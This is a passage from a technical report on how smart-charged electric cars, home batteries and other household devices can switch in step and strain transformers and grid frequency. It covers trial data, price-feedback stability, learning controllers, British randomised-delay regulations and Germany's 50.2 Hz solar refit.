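The two power columns nearly match, as expected if the events had no effect on this group. Between 23:00 and 03:00 about 15 per cent of the cars were charging, five or six times the share in the late afternoon. Sygensys calculated from the system operator's 2021 scenarios that 10 to 12 per cent of cars would be charging at the peak if charging were unmanaged. Smart charging therefore seems to have moved the peak to the night and made it somewhat higher. The 15 per cent is an average over several hours, so the share was probably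 higher in the busiest half-hour.

On a street of cars like these, night-time demand would exceed evening demand once about two in three homes had one. These cars probably charge at more varied times than those in the SSEN trial because their owners are on different tariffs. The 30 per cent threshold suits a street where most cars follow one timetable, so a network operator needs to know the mix of tariffs and aggregators on a street as well as the number of cars. Britain has about six battery cars for every hundred households, well below either threshold, though ownership varies from street to street.

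### Movement within seconds

CrowdFlex used half-hourly measurements, but frequency depends on what happens within seconds. Sygensys describes two incidents from May 2021 in which separately owned equipment reacted that quickly. In Texas, after a fault at a power station that lasted a twentieth of a second, solar farms up to 200 miles away cut their output by more than 1,100 MW in total. In Australia, the system operator estimated that 5 per cent (range 3 to 11 per cent) of South Australia's small solar systems disconnected during a disturbance that began in Queensland, even though voltage and frequency in South Australia stayed fairly steady.

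Five per cent is more than the 2 per cent of cars that Sygensys used to illustrate a dangerous step. These solar systems switched off because their electronics reacted to the same disturbance in similar ways, not because a company told them to. Car chargers use similar electronics. The incidents are strong evidence for that one cause of herding, but they don't show whether prices or aggregators also cause it.

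For prices, the closest thing to a measurement in seconds is a graph of British grid frequency around midnight on 2 December 2021, which Sygensys took from the system operator's records. The rate of change of frequency jumped at 00:00 and again at 00:30, when Octopus Energy's Go tariff dropped to 7.5p per kWh. Sygensys says that a small but growing number of devices switch on the instant a cheap half-hour begins and that their effect is visible in the graph, but cautions that the match in timing does not demonstrate causation.

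The note is a better guide than the graph, which covers a single night. The jump at midnight came half an hour before the Go tariff's cheap period, so something other than that cheap period caused at least that jump. Everyone in the British market trades in half-hour blocks, so power stations and interconnectors also have reasons to change their output when a new block starts.

It is also hard to tell how much of the jumps one tariff caused. The graph's scale ends at 0.03 Hz per second. If the grid stored 120 GVA.s that night, a change that fast would take a sudden 144 MW change in power, equal to about 20,000 chargers switching on together. NESO's 2021 analysis covered 18,000 households that had switched to Go, and 68 per cent of the car owners who switched used a timer. If all 18,000 had cars, and half of those with timers were plugged in, about 6,000 would have started charging at 00:30,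 adding roughly 43 MW. The tariff may have had many more customers by December 2021, so cars could explain anything from a small part of the jump to most of it.

Timers matter in their own right because they work without an aggregator. Only 18 per cent of the car owners who switched to Go used automated smart charging. On Octopus's Agile tariff, whose prices change every half-hour and differ from day to day, 24 per cent used automated charging and 44 per cent used timers. NESO warned in 2021 that widespread use of tariffs with fixed cheap hours could create a new peak.

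A change to the Go tariff allows a better test than one night's graph. The tariff's cheap period began at 00:30 in 2021, but at 23:30 by the time of the SSEN paper. If cars cause the jump, it should have moved an hour earlier too. The system operator publishes its frequency records, so anyone could average several hundred nights before and after the change and compare them. This would be an easy way to begin the investigation that Bell recommended.

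### Norway

Norway's drivers took up electric cars early, and its system operator, Statnett, has studied how many home chargers run at once. Opstad, Bakken and colleagues found in *Flexibility from electric vehicles* that households with smart charging used less power in the evening peak and more in off-peak hours. More cars also charged at the same time in cold weather, when electric heating uses the most power. In SINTEF's *EV charging analysis with high EV penetration in the Nordic region*, most cars that follow prices charge in the cheapest hour of the night. But that result comes from a model, where cars that all follow the same price are bound to charge in the same hour.

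ERPECNews Live's *Norway no longer fears blackouts from rising EV demand* quotes an adviser at the country's electric vehicle association, who says Norwegian energy companies no longer see electric cars as a threat to the grid. The article adds that charging took 1.6 TWh in 2024, out of national consumption of 139 TWh. The association represents car owners, and an annual total doesn't show how much power the cars draw at once. Charging would draw about 180 MW if spread evenly over the year, but about 1.1 GW if packed into four hours a night.

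Changes to Norway's electricity subsidy would also allow a test of whether prices cause cars to charge at the same time. Until September 2023 the subsidy depended on the average price over a month, so a household that charged its car in the cheapest hours kept the saving. The subsidy then followed the hourly price, which reduced the saving. In October 2025 the government introduced a fixed price of 50 øre per kWh, which removed the saving for households that chose it. The supplier Lyse then closed its smart-charging service on 27 April 2026, as its *Hvorfor ble smartlading avviklet* ("Why smart charging was discontinued") explains. If prices do cause the bunching, the night-time peak should shrink in homes that took the fixed price and persist in the others. The evening peak may well grow in its place.

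### Competing aggregators and actual power cuts

The SSEN trial had one aggregator, and OVO and Ohme moved together at NESO's request. Neither case shows what several aggregators do on one street when each is trying to minimize its own customers' bills. Testing that would require a street where at least two aggregators each steer many cars, readings from its transformer about every second, and a log from each company of when it switched each car. An engineer could use the logs to separate cars that followed a price from those that followed a command or a timer, and to see whether the companies chose the same minute or only the same hour. That difference has little effect on the transformer but a large effect on grid frequency.

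Sygensys and the SSEN researchers both treat a failure caused by household charging as something to prevent, and neither describes one that has happened. In 2022 Sygensys judged that the effect of cars and other devices switching on at cheap half-hours was problematic but still small enough for the system operator to manage. The United Kingdom has many more electric cars now than it did then.

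## Finding out why separate optimisers fall into step

A jump in charging at one in the morning can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. If the cars followed a tariff's timetable, the supplier can stagger the cheap hours. If one company's software chose the hour, that company can change it. But if the fleets were following a price that their own response moved, every program may have worked as designed, and no single company can fix the problem.

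The table lists five causes, roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Several can act at once. For example, the 01:00 peak in the SSEN trial probably resulted from both a common price and a single scheduling program.

| Cause | What the records would show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Common clock or tariff boundary | Devices change power at the same clock time every day, whatever the wholesale price | Move the boundary and see whether the change moves with it |
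| Common price, forecast or warning | The time varies from day to day and matches a cheap period or a message | Compare with similar customers who did not receive the signal |
| Similar algorithms | Devices on the same software move more closely together than others following the same price | Give each company's software the same cars and prices and compare the schedules |
| Stored need | The jump is larger after a longer expensive spell | Compare equal price falls after short and long expensive spells |
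| Feedback | Price and demand overshoot in turn, too high and then too low | See whether the swings grow as more devices respond |

### Clocks, prices and shared software

Of the possible causes, a tariff boundary is the easiest to identify in the data. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviews a British field experiment with 708 solar and battery installations in low-income households. Electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 am, and the homes' imports peaked at 2 am, about 40 per cent above their evening peak before the installation.

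Forecasts and warnings can synchronise devices even when prices don't change. Two aggregators that buy the same weather forecast will make the same mistake on the same day, and a storm warning could make every home battery fill up in case of a power cut. An investigator therefore needs to know when forecasts and alerts went out, as well as the prices.

Competitors' programs can choose the same half-hour without sharing any code. The scheduling method described earlier fills the cheapest half-hours first, and any program that solves this problem correctly for the same car and prices will reach the same answer. Another useful test is to replay the event with the price of one half-hour raised by a penny. If the whole fleet moves to a different half-hour, the software responds too abruptly to price changes, which also makes feedback more likely.

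### Need that builds up during expensive hours

Devices can also fall into step because they have all been waiting for a lower price. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013) showed this in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* with a simple model of a million consumers. Each consumer buys whenever the market price is at or below the highest price they will accept. Buying satisfies the need, so this limit then drops to a random lower value, and it occasionally rises while the consumer waits. When the market price falls far enough, many consumers buy at once.

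Demand in this model peaked at more than 100 times its average. The ratio is so high partly because on average only about one consumer in a thousand was buying, so at 100 times the average about a tenth were buying. The model also leaves out all demand that does not respond to price, which raises the ratio further. More important for a diagnosis, the peaks appeared with every kind of price series that Krause and colleagues tried, including one made from a century of Dow Jones share values.

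Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic model in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*. They simulated homes that each use 0.5 kW on average and have a battery. A controller charges the battery at full power when the hourly price is below a limit, and runs the home on the battery when the price is above it. The limit rises as the battery empties. Every home has the same battery and the same cost-minimising settings. The controllers do not forecast, and the price is a random series with the same average and spread as German market prices.

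The largest batteries, at 40 kWh, cut a household's costs to less than a quarter. But the homes' demand no longer averaged out. Total demand never exceeded twice its average without batteries, but with them it was often close to zero or close to its maximum. If each battery charges at 2 kW, that maximum is 2.5 kW a home, five times the average. The highest peaks typically came after electricity had been expensive for a long time and every battery was empty, and sometimes while electricity was still fairly scarce.

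Identical batteries with identical settings are close to the worst case. Real homes vary, but some kinds of variety do not help. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid for power in a local market every five minutes. Each one bid more the further its room was above the thermostat setting, and only those that bid at least the market price could run. The market also kept their total demand below 70 per cent of their combined power, to protect the local line.

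The price stayed at $42 per MWh for six hours, and few air conditioners ran. The rooms started at different temperatures but had warmed to nearly the same temperature after about 200 minutes. When the price fell to $20, demand rose to the limit and stayed there. When the price fell to $9 six hours later, demand swung widely.

Giving the homes different thermostat settings had little effect, because the bids depend on the gap between a room's temperature and its setting, and those gaps had still converged. An investigator should therefore measure variety in whatever triggers the device, such as how empty the batteries are, because customers' preferences can vary even when their devices are ready to switch on together.

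### When the response moves the price

Feedback is the hardest cause to find, because it can arise among fleets that are each stable on their own. The example below is invented and uses round numbers, not market data.

Suppose aggregators cut demand by *b* MW for each £1 rise in the price per MWh, and the price rises by *d* pounds for each extra MW of demand. Suppose also that they all react to the last price. If demand is *x* MW above the level at which the market would settle, the price is *d* × *x* pounds too high. Aggregators respond by moving demand to *b* × *d* × *x* MW below that level, which makes the next price too low. Each round multiplies the error by *b* × *d* and reverses its direction, so the swings die out only if *b* × *d* is below 1.

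If *d* is 0.005, an extra 1,000 MW raises the price by £5. One aggregator with *b* = 100 gives *bd* = 0.5, which is stable. Three such aggregators have a combined *b* of 300, which gives *bd* = 1.5, and the swings grow.

Aggregators can restore stability by moving only a fraction *k* of the way to their new target each round. The error is then multiplied by 1 − *k*(1 + *b* × *d*) each round. This multiplier has to lie between −1 and 1, so *k* must be below 2 / (1 + *b* × *d*), or 0.8 for the three aggregators. The table shows how far the price is from its settling point, in pounds per MWh, when it starts £10 too high.

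| Round | One aggregator | Three aggregators | Three aggregators, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +10.00 | +10.00 | +10.00 |
| 1 | −5.00 | −15.00 | −2.50 |
| 2 | +2.50 | +22.50 | +0.63 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −33.75 | −0.16 |
| 4 | +0.63 | +50.63 | +0.04 |

A regulator who tested each of the three aggregators separately would pass all of them, but the highest safe value of *k* also depends on how many others are responding. With ten aggregators of this size it falls to 0.33, so the setting of 0.5 that works for three would fail. An aggregator therefore cannot calculate its safe setting without knowing how strongly the others respond.

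The value of *d* is realistic. Hirth fitted a curve to German prices for 2025 that rises with the cube of the demand left over after wind and solar. At 30 GW of leftover demand, the price rises by about €5 per MWh for each extra GW, the same slope as in the example. At 60 GW the curve is four times as steep, which would make even the single aggregator unstable. The same fleet could therefore be harmless on a windy night and cause swings on a windless winter evening.

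The value of *b* depends on the software as much as on the number of devices. In CrowdFlex, OVO's cars raised their demand by 0.2 to 0.3 kW each on request, so a response of 100 MW would take 330,000 to 500,000 cars. But software that always picks the cheapest half-hour can move every car that is free to shift, even if prices differ by only a penny. The effective *b* is then far higher than you would expect from the size of the fleet.

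### What the theory of price feedback adds

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, proved a general version of this condition. In their model, a system operator assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one and sets the price at the cost of supplying it, and consumers then respond to that price. The market is stable if demand is always less price-elastic than supply, meaning that a 1 per cent change in price changes the quantity demanded by a smaller percentage than the quantity supplied. When supply and demand are straight lines, comparing their slopes is an equivalent test, and the ratio of the slopes is exactly *b* × *d*.

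Passing the test guarantees stability, but a market that fails it may still be stable. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example in which the elasticity ratio reaches 2 at some prices and the market still settles. A stable market can also be very volatile. Their upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1 / (1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5.

Replacing the operator's assumption with better forecasts, based on several past periods, could not make the market settle from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05. The forecasts did calm small disturbances up to a ratio of about 3. Customers who ignore the price steady the market, so a small group of customers on real-time prices is unlikely to destabilise it.

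The feedback can also run through the devices' own stored energy. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2018) derives a multiplier like the one in the example for a group of bidding devices. This multiplier is more likely to fall below −1, where swings grow, when devices charge quickly, lose energy quickly and lower their bids steeply as they fill up.

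The stable example has a multiplier of 0.8 and the unstable one −1.175. The unstable example is unrealistic, because it would settle with about 103 per cent of the devices switched on. With the scaling used in the stable example, the unstable one would have a multiplier of 0.45. The formula helps explain which features of a device matter, but the simulated air conditioners are better evidence that such swings can happen.

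### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Many household devices follow prices published a day ahead, so their response feeds back into prices once a day. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) simulated this with a simplified Nordic market. Suppliers forecast tomorrow's demand from recent days and buy that amount, which sets tomorrow's hourly prices. Automated customers see those prices and move their consumption away from the expensive hours. This makes the forecast wrong, and suppliers have to correct the difference in the balancing market, where electricity costs more.

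A small share of flexible customers lowered total costs, but beyond a certain share the balancing costs rose steeply. Flexible customers always paid less than the others because suppliers spread the balancing costs over everyone, so each customer had a reason to become flexible even as the total bill rose.

Kühnlenz and colleagues also tested a remedy that European power exchanges already offer. A supplier submits several possible daily profiles for its customers, the auction selects one, and the supplier keeps its customers' devices to that profile. Costs stayed low whatever the share of flexible customers. The simulation probably overstates the original problem, because it leaves out the intraday market, in which suppliers can correct some errors before delivery. It also represents each customer's daily demand as a smooth wave that can only move earlier or later, so it cannot show what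 share of flexible customers would cause trouble in a real market.

### The case that prices spread devices out

Hirth argues that feedback usually has the opposite effect. If companies expect their fleets to charge in the cheapest hour, they buy more electricity for that hour. This raises the price in that hour, and some of the charging moves to other hours until the price is the same in every hour when the fleets charge. Not every supplier has to forecast this correctly, because trading firms can profit by spotting the pattern and buying in advance.

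To test the argument, Hirth simulated 100 German households for a year, half of them with an 8 kWh battery. When prices stayed at their actual 2025 values whatever the batteries did, the batteries raised the local peak by 83 per cent. When prices responded to the batteries, the peak fell by 6 per cent, and the batteries all charged or discharged in perfect step for only 7 hours, down from 169. This was partly because the gap between high and low prices narrowed, so the batteries traded less and mostly stored the home's own solar power, which varies from house to house.

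Cars gave a similar contrast. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, found that price-following cars in half of the homes raised the peak by 260 per cent when prices were fixed and by 5 per cent when prices responded to demand. Of the 38 earlier simulations in the review, 34 ignored this response. The 5 per cent figure is adjusted for the extra electricity that cars consume. Without that adjustment, the peak rose by about a quarter, which is more relevant for a transformer because its temperature depends on the actual load.

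Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, reduces the question to a formula. When prices respond, a street's batteries charge at a peak of

*s* × √(*r* × *E*)

Here *E* is the energy that all flexible devices in the country store during the night, and *s* is the street's share of it. The rate *r* is how fast national demand, minus wind and solar output, falls towards its lowest point and rises again. In the German simulation *E* is 76 GWh and *r* is 3.9 GW per hour, so national charging peaks at about 17 GW, or 91 kW for each of 190,000 identical neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood's other demand at that hour is 68 kW, so the total is 159 kW, just below the old evening peak of 169 kW. With fixed prices, 50 batteries charging at 4 kW each would raise the total to 268 kW.

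The margin is thin, since a neighbourhood with 56 batteries instead of the average 50 would match its old peak, and one with 75 would exceed it by about a fifth. The formula also applies only once the national fleet is large enough to move the price, which in the German case takes about 19 GWh of overnight charging. Below that level, batteries charge at full power in the cheapest hours, as they do with fixed prices. An early cluster of batteries or cars in one suburb can therefore overload its transformer years before the national price spreads out their charging.

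### Evidence that would decide between them

Kühnlenz and Hirth mainly disagree about whether day-ahead purchases already allow for the customers' response. Hirth's simulations assume they do, although the car study mentions anecdotal evidence that suppliers do not yet anticipate it. Comparing suppliers' records of what they bought for each half-hour with what their customers then used could settle the matter. Repeated shortfalls in the cheapest hours would mean that suppliers had ignored the response. Shortfalls that move between hours from day to day would suggest that fleets are chasing a price that keeps moving. Small, irregular errors would support Hirth's assumption. Half-hourly settlement gives British suppliers a reason to predict the response better.

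The argument is strongest for aggregators that buy the electricity and control their customers' devices themselves, because they can keep to the schedule they bought. Hirth acknowledges that identical batteries responding automatically to a published price can all shift from one hour to another, because their shift does not change that price. For the same reason, the argument does not apply to fixed time-of-use tariffs.

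Field studies do not settle the question. Hirth lists six, and five of them, including the SSEN trial, found a new peak. In four of those five, the peak appeared under a time-of-use tariff. Only two of the six tested prices that follow the wholesale market. The Danish study found a new peak and the Dutch one did not. Both took place when few electric cars were on the road, so any effect on the national price would have been weak.

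Hirth's models use time steps of an hour or, in some runs, a quarter of an hour. They cannot show whether cars that charge in the same hour also start in the same second, so the results are relevant to transformers but not to grid frequency.

### Controllers that learn

Controllers that learn by trial and error might learn to avoid one another's busy hours, or all learn to use the same cheap hours. Each learns from prices that the others help to set, so a schedule that saved money last month may stop saving it when the others change theirs.

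Recent experiments have mostly tested controllers designed to work together. *Optimization without Future Compromises* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a method for coordinating households' plans. Its combined cost of power peaks and discomfort was about 36 per cent lower than that of a standard method for training several agents, and its highest peak was 13.8 kW lower than that of an existing coordination method. *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) uses one learning controller to set payments for three homes that share a capacity limit. On a test day, the controller cut their combined peak from 11.89 to 7.60 kW without a significant rebound. Neither experiment involved rival companies.

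*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) studies a setting a little closer to competition, in which each building's own controller minimises that building's bill. However, the buildings also share a cap on total consumption and exchange information over a communication network, and competing aggregators currently do neither.

The simulation in *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling rival fleets. Each car charger learns on its own, using the price, the battery's charge and the time available, and some groups mix two learning algorithms. Because the prices come from real solar production data, the simulation is better suited to showing whether chargers bunch around a common price than whether their response destabilises that price.

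A test for instability would need separately trained controllers that share no information, in a market whose price responds to their total demand. The experimenter should add controllers one at a time and let the earlier ones keep learning. In the worked example, the swings die out with one aggregator, stay the same size with two and grow with three, so an experiment with only one would miss the problem.

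## Setting rules inside the device

Each device can follow some safety rules without coordination. A charger can wait a random time before it starts, a battery can adjust its power when the grid's frequency moves, and either can stay connected through a brief fault. These rules suit a market where competing aggregators cannot see what each other's fleets are doing. But manufacturers build the rules into equipment that stays in people's homes for years, so a badly chosen setting is slow and expensive to correct.

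### Waiting a random time

With a randomised delay, each device waits a random number of seconds before it changes power. If a cheap period begins at 00:30 and the longest delay is ten minutes, one charger might start at 00:31:12 and its neighbour at 00:38:40. Across a large fleet, the starts spread almost evenly over the ten minutes.

When a change of *P* gigawatts spreads evenly over *T* minutes, total demand changes by *P* / *T* gigawatts each minute. A 10 GW change over ten minutes is therefore 1 GW a minute, or about 170 MW in any ten seconds. That is less than a tenth of the 2 GW step that would take British grid frequency to its rate-of-change limit, so the delay works well against sudden steps in demand.

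It does less to limit ramps. Interconnectors ramping at up to 275 MW a minute have already pushed British frequency just outside its operational limits, and a 10 GW change at that rate would take about 36 minutes. The table shows how large a change shorter delays can handle, and how much they disrupt a device meant to run in one particular half-hour.

| Longest delay | Largest change within 275 MW a minute | Equivalent in 7 kW chargers | Average share of the chosen half-hour missed |
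|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.75 GW | 393,000 | 17% |
| 20 minutes | 5.5 GW | 786,000 | 33% |
| 30 minutes | 8.25 GW | 1,179,000 | 50% |

A ten-minute delay is enough if about a fifth of the United Kingdom's 1.8 million battery cars start together. A much larger fleet would need a longer one, but a long delay defeats the purpose of following half-hourly prices.

A delay of up to ten minutes costs drivers almost nothing if their tariff has a long cheap period. A car that needs 7 kWh finishes a few minutes later, still at the cheap rate. Only a car that needs the whole period has to finish charging at the higher rate. Ten minutes at 7 kW is 1.2 kWh, which adds at most 22p a night at the rates of 7.5p and 26p per kWh that Octopus Energy has advertised.

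For a given maximum delay, spreading the starts evenly keeps the ramp gentlest, because any pattern that favours some minutes makes the ramp steeper in those minutes. For the same reason, two short random delays work less well than one long one. Suppose an aggregator's server holds back each car's instruction for a random time of up to ten minutes, and the charger then adds its own random wait of up to ten minutes. The starts spread over twenty minutes but bunch in the middle, so the steepest ramp is the same as with a single ten-minute delay, although drivers wait twice as long on average.

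The random numbers also have to differ between devices. Software usually generates them from a starting value, and if every charger of one model used the time of day as that value, they could all choose the same delay. An engineer can check for this by sending the same signal to two identical chargers in the same second, and repeating the test several times.

### What British law requires

Great Britain has required a randomised delay on new private car chargers since 2022. BEIS's impact assessment, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), explains that the department, then responsible for energy, feared that many chargers would start or stop together, for example when the price dropped, and make the grid harder to balance.

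*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) apply the delay whenever a charger would start, or would raise or lower its power. The delay therefore also staggers cars that stop charging at the end of a cheap period, which would push frequency up if they all stopped at once.

The UK government's draft replacement, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026), would extend the duty to home batteries sold as smart and to most electric heating. The table compares the two texts.

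| | 2021 regulations | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Private car chargers | Private car chargers, smart home batteries, heat pumps (except air-to-air ones), storage heaters and some water heaters |
| Default delay | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Longest delay the device must support | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Who can change the length remotely | Not specified | The company that controls the device |
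| Owner's right to cancel | Each time the delay would apply | One event only, after which the delay returns |
| Other cases with no delay | An equivalent delay has already applied, or the charger is providing "response DSR services" | A company directly controls the service the device is providing |

The change to the owner's right to cancel closes a loophole. DESNZ found that some companies had read the 2021 wording as permission to let owners switch the delay off permanently.

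The draft also drops the 2021 exception for devices whose instructions have already been randomly delayed. An aggregator that spreads out its own instructions could then avoid a second delay only if its fleet fell under the new exemption for directly controlled services.

### The exemption for fleets under an aggregator's control

It makes sense to exempt some services, because devices that an aggregator uses to sell fast frequency response to NESO have to act within about a second, and a ten-minute delay would make them useless for that. In *Smart charge point regulations explained*, the charger manufacturer myenergi reads the 2021 exemption as covering any charger that is providing demand-side response (DSR), a change in consumption made in answer to a signal. It also tells owners that it will enrol their chargers in services run by Axle Energy. Enrolment alone doesn't remove the delay,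 because the exemption applies only while a charger is providing the service.

The 2026 draft is much broader. It defines flexibility services as any that change how much electricity a device uses, or when, and it lifts the delay whenever a company directly controls the service. On a plain reading, this includes a fleet that an aggregator instructs to charge at two in the morning only because power is cheap then. DESNZ describes the policy just as broadly, saying that no delay applies when a device is responding to a company's instructions. The draft does not make clear, however, whether a company is directly controlling a charger that receives its schedule at six in the evening and follows it at two.

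The exemption matters because each device that skips the delay adds to the step. If a 10 GW change were coming and one device in five skipped the delay, 2 GW would still arrive at once, enough to reach that limit on the rate of change even if the delay worked perfectly on the other 8 GW. Devices in aggregators' fleets are also the most likely to switch at the same time, as the SSEN trial's peak at one in the morning suggests.

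DESNZ summarises the draft as requiring devices to deliver the delay "in aggregate" where there is a risk of herding. That would be a sensible rule for aggregators, since a company could spread its fleet's starts on both sides of a price change and lose less of the cheap half-hour. But the draft's regulation on delay contains neither phrase. It requires each device to apply the delay, then exempts directly controlled ones. DESNZ intends to cover the exempt devices through conditions in the new licence for companies that control household devices.

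A narrower exemption would reduce the need for those conditions. It could cover only services that require a response within a minute or so. The delay would still apply to fleets that follow prices published hours ahead, since they have plenty of time to stagger their responses.

Neither text sets a minimum for delays that a company adjusts remotely, so a company could apparently cut the delay to zero. The draft also gives NESO no power to lengthen it. The aggregator would control the setting, and it earns more from a short delay. A charger that follows its own timer might have nobody to adjust its delay.

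### When the new rules start

DESNZ expected to put the appliance regulations before Parliament in the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still describing them as a future requirement. New smart batteries, chargers and heating would have to meet the standards from 31 December 2027. DESNZ also said that the definitions of the appliances had changed since the consultation. The changes to the delay on chargers take effect earlier, six months after ministers make the regulations. DESNZ had hoped they would take effect in the last quarter of 2026, but 2027 now looks more likely. Until the new regulations take effect, the 2021 rules apply to chargers and no equivalent duty covers batteries or heating.

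Even then, the rules will apply only to new equipment. The 76,000 certified home batteries that installers fitted in 2025 and the first half of 2026 can keep switching without a delay. The draft also exempts replacements for faulty heating appliances and batteries until the end of 2029. The grid will therefore have a mixture of devices with and without the delay for years, and anyone estimating a step needs to know the proportions.

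Power cuts are another source of herding, because everything that was running restarts when the supply returns. DESNZ proposes that smart appliances should restart after a random delay, and that those under a company's control should cancel their old schedules and wait for new instructions. A person who switches something on by hand would not have to wait. DESNZ plans to make these rules voluntary at first and compulsory from 2029, which is hard to reconcile with BEIS's view in 2021 that voluntary standards for chargers would not protect the grid well enough.

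The delay also solves only part of the restart problem. After an hour without power on a cold evening, all the heat pumps in a district may need to run for hours to warm the houses again. Ten minutes of random delay removes the initial jump in demand, but after that the heat pumps all run at the same time. Network operators would still have to reconnect districts in stages.

### Objections to the delay

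One objection is that the same regulations create new times when many devices may switch together. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* define peak hours as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays. New chargers come with default charging hours outside those times, which owners can accept, change or remove. The obvious default start is 10 pm. If a fifth of the country's battery cars waited until then, about 2.5 GW of charging would start over the next ten minutes, or 250 MW a minute, close to the interconnectors' ramp rate. The draft would apply the same default hours to home batteries and some functions of heating appliances.

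But the rules don't require every charger to have the same default. A manufacturer could give each one its own start time between 10 pm and 3 am, which would cut the ramp to about 8 MW a minute. It would also reduce the number of cars charging at once on a street, which the ten-minute delay hardly does. If 18 cars each charged for an hour, about four would be charging at any moment, instead of all 18. This would be cheap and would need no change in the law.

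A car can also bypass the rule, because the duty falls on the charger. Some drivers charge from an ordinary socket with a simple cable. The draft expressly excludes these cables, though a socket supplies only about a third of a home charger's power. Other drivers set a timer in the car. The legal wording seems to require the charger to delay charging in this case too, since it covers any moment when current would start to flow. But the charger would have to detect the car's request and block it for a few minutes, and the text does not state this explicitly.

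The remaining worry is compliance, and the permanent off-switches show that it is justified. BEIS counted 900 to 1,100 charger models on sale in 2021, from 90 to 100 manufacturers, so checking the paperwork for each model is a large job. Measuring what chargers do in real homes at the start of a cheap period would be a better check. Second-by-second readings from a few hundred homes would show whether the starts spread over ten minutes or cluster in the first few seconds.

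The main argument for the delay is that it costs little. It is a small piece of software in a charger that already has a clock and an internet connection. BEIS estimated that the whole 2021 package, which also covered cyber security and smart functions, would cost £130 million over 30 years and bring benefits of £700 million. BEIS did not put a value on grid stability, so the £700 million comes from moving charging to cheaper times. Nobody has shown how much the delay itself saves, but it would not have to save much to cover its cost.

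Owners probably tolerate the delay well when the car is plugged in all night, since an average wait of five minutes makes no difference by morning. It is more annoying for a driver who plugs in, sees nothing happen and assumes the charger is broken. BEAMA, which represents equipment manufacturers, has asked the government to keep the delays to a minimum. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, argues that people will trust smart devices only if companies are open about how delays and overrides work. A countdown and a cancel button on the charger's screen would address many of these concerns.

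### How a German safety rule made solar panels switch together

Randomised delay applies to devices that respond to clock times or prices. Devices can also respond to grid frequency, which they can measure at their own socket without an internet connection. The simplest method is to switch a device off when the frequency crosses a set threshold, but this caused serious problems in Germany.

From the mid-2000s, German technical rules required small generators, including rooftop solar panels, to disconnect as soon as frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This was reasonable when there were few of them, because disconnecting generators lowers a high frequency and engineers wanted small generators off the network during a disturbance. But by the end of 2011 Germany had about 25 GW of solar panels, most of them on local networks where thresholds like this applied.

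On a sunny day, a small rise in frequency could therefore have switched off many gigawatts within a fraction of a second. The operators of the continental European grid held 3 GW of their fastest reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large power stations, so a mild surplus could have become a shortage far larger than they had planned for. Frequency does sometimes go that high. In November 2006 a disturbance split the continental grid into three parts, and frequency in the north-eastern part, which had too much power, rose well above 50.2 Hz.

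Germany replaced the threshold with a gradual reduction. New solar installations there now reduce their output by 40 per cent for each hertz above 50.2, and disconnect only at 51.5 Hz. If 10 GW of panels were running when frequency reached 50.3 Hz, the old rule would have cut all 10 GW, while the new one would cut 400 MW.

Older installations needed a refit. In 2011 the consultancy Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million. The German government ordered the refit in 2012 for about 315,000 installations larger than 10 kW, so the estimate works out at roughly €200 to €560 each. Electricity customers paid through their bills. Many installations only needed new settings, but somebody still had to visit each one.

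The danger came from giving every solar installation the same setting, even though the owners had followed the rules and each installation worked as designed. Britain's ten o'clock default has the same weakness, but its random delay makes the consequences far milder, and the default can be changed remotely in chargers that accept software updates.

### Choosing a gradual response to frequency

The German experience supports using a slope, but a slope needs careful settings too. Suppose 300,000 cars are charging at 7 kW, a total of 2.1 GW, on a grid with 102 GVA.s of stored energy. If every charger switched off at 49.8 Hz, the loss of demand would push frequency up by about half a hertz per second. Without any other response, frequency would pass the upper limit of 50.5 Hz in about 1.4 seconds. If the chargers switched back on once frequency recovered, the cycle would repeat.

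Now suppose each charger reduces its power steadily as frequency falls, from full power at 49.8 Hz to nothing at 49.3 Hz. At 49.79 Hz the fleet cuts only 42 MW. If the grid were 500 MW short, frequency would settle at about 49.68 Hz, where the chargers' cut equals the shortfall.

This works only if the chargers respond quickly. When they react late, they correct for a frequency that has already changed, and they overshoot. For a response that follows frequency in proportion after a fixed lag, the swings die out only if

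*K* × (*f*₀ / 2*E*) × *τ* < π / 2

Here *K* is the response in gigawatts per hertz, *τ* is the lag in seconds, and *f*₀ and *E* are the normal frequency and the stored energy, as before. The example fleet has a *K* of 4.2, so its lag must be under about 1.5 seconds. This calculation leaves out other reserves and the slight slowing of ordinary motors at low frequency. Both would normally steady the grid, so the true limit is probably looser.

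Car charging may well be too slow for such a steep slope. The charger only signals a current limit to the car, which has up to five seconds to comply under the international standard, IEC 61851. With a five-second lag, *K* has to stay below about 1.3 GW per hertz. Spreading the 2.1 GW over a slope that gentle would take 1.6 Hz, but relays start cutting off districts at 48.8 Hz, only 1.2 Hz below the normal 50 Hz. A sensible rule would therefore use only part of slow chargers' power, or reserve the steep slope for home batteries, whose electronics can respond much faster.

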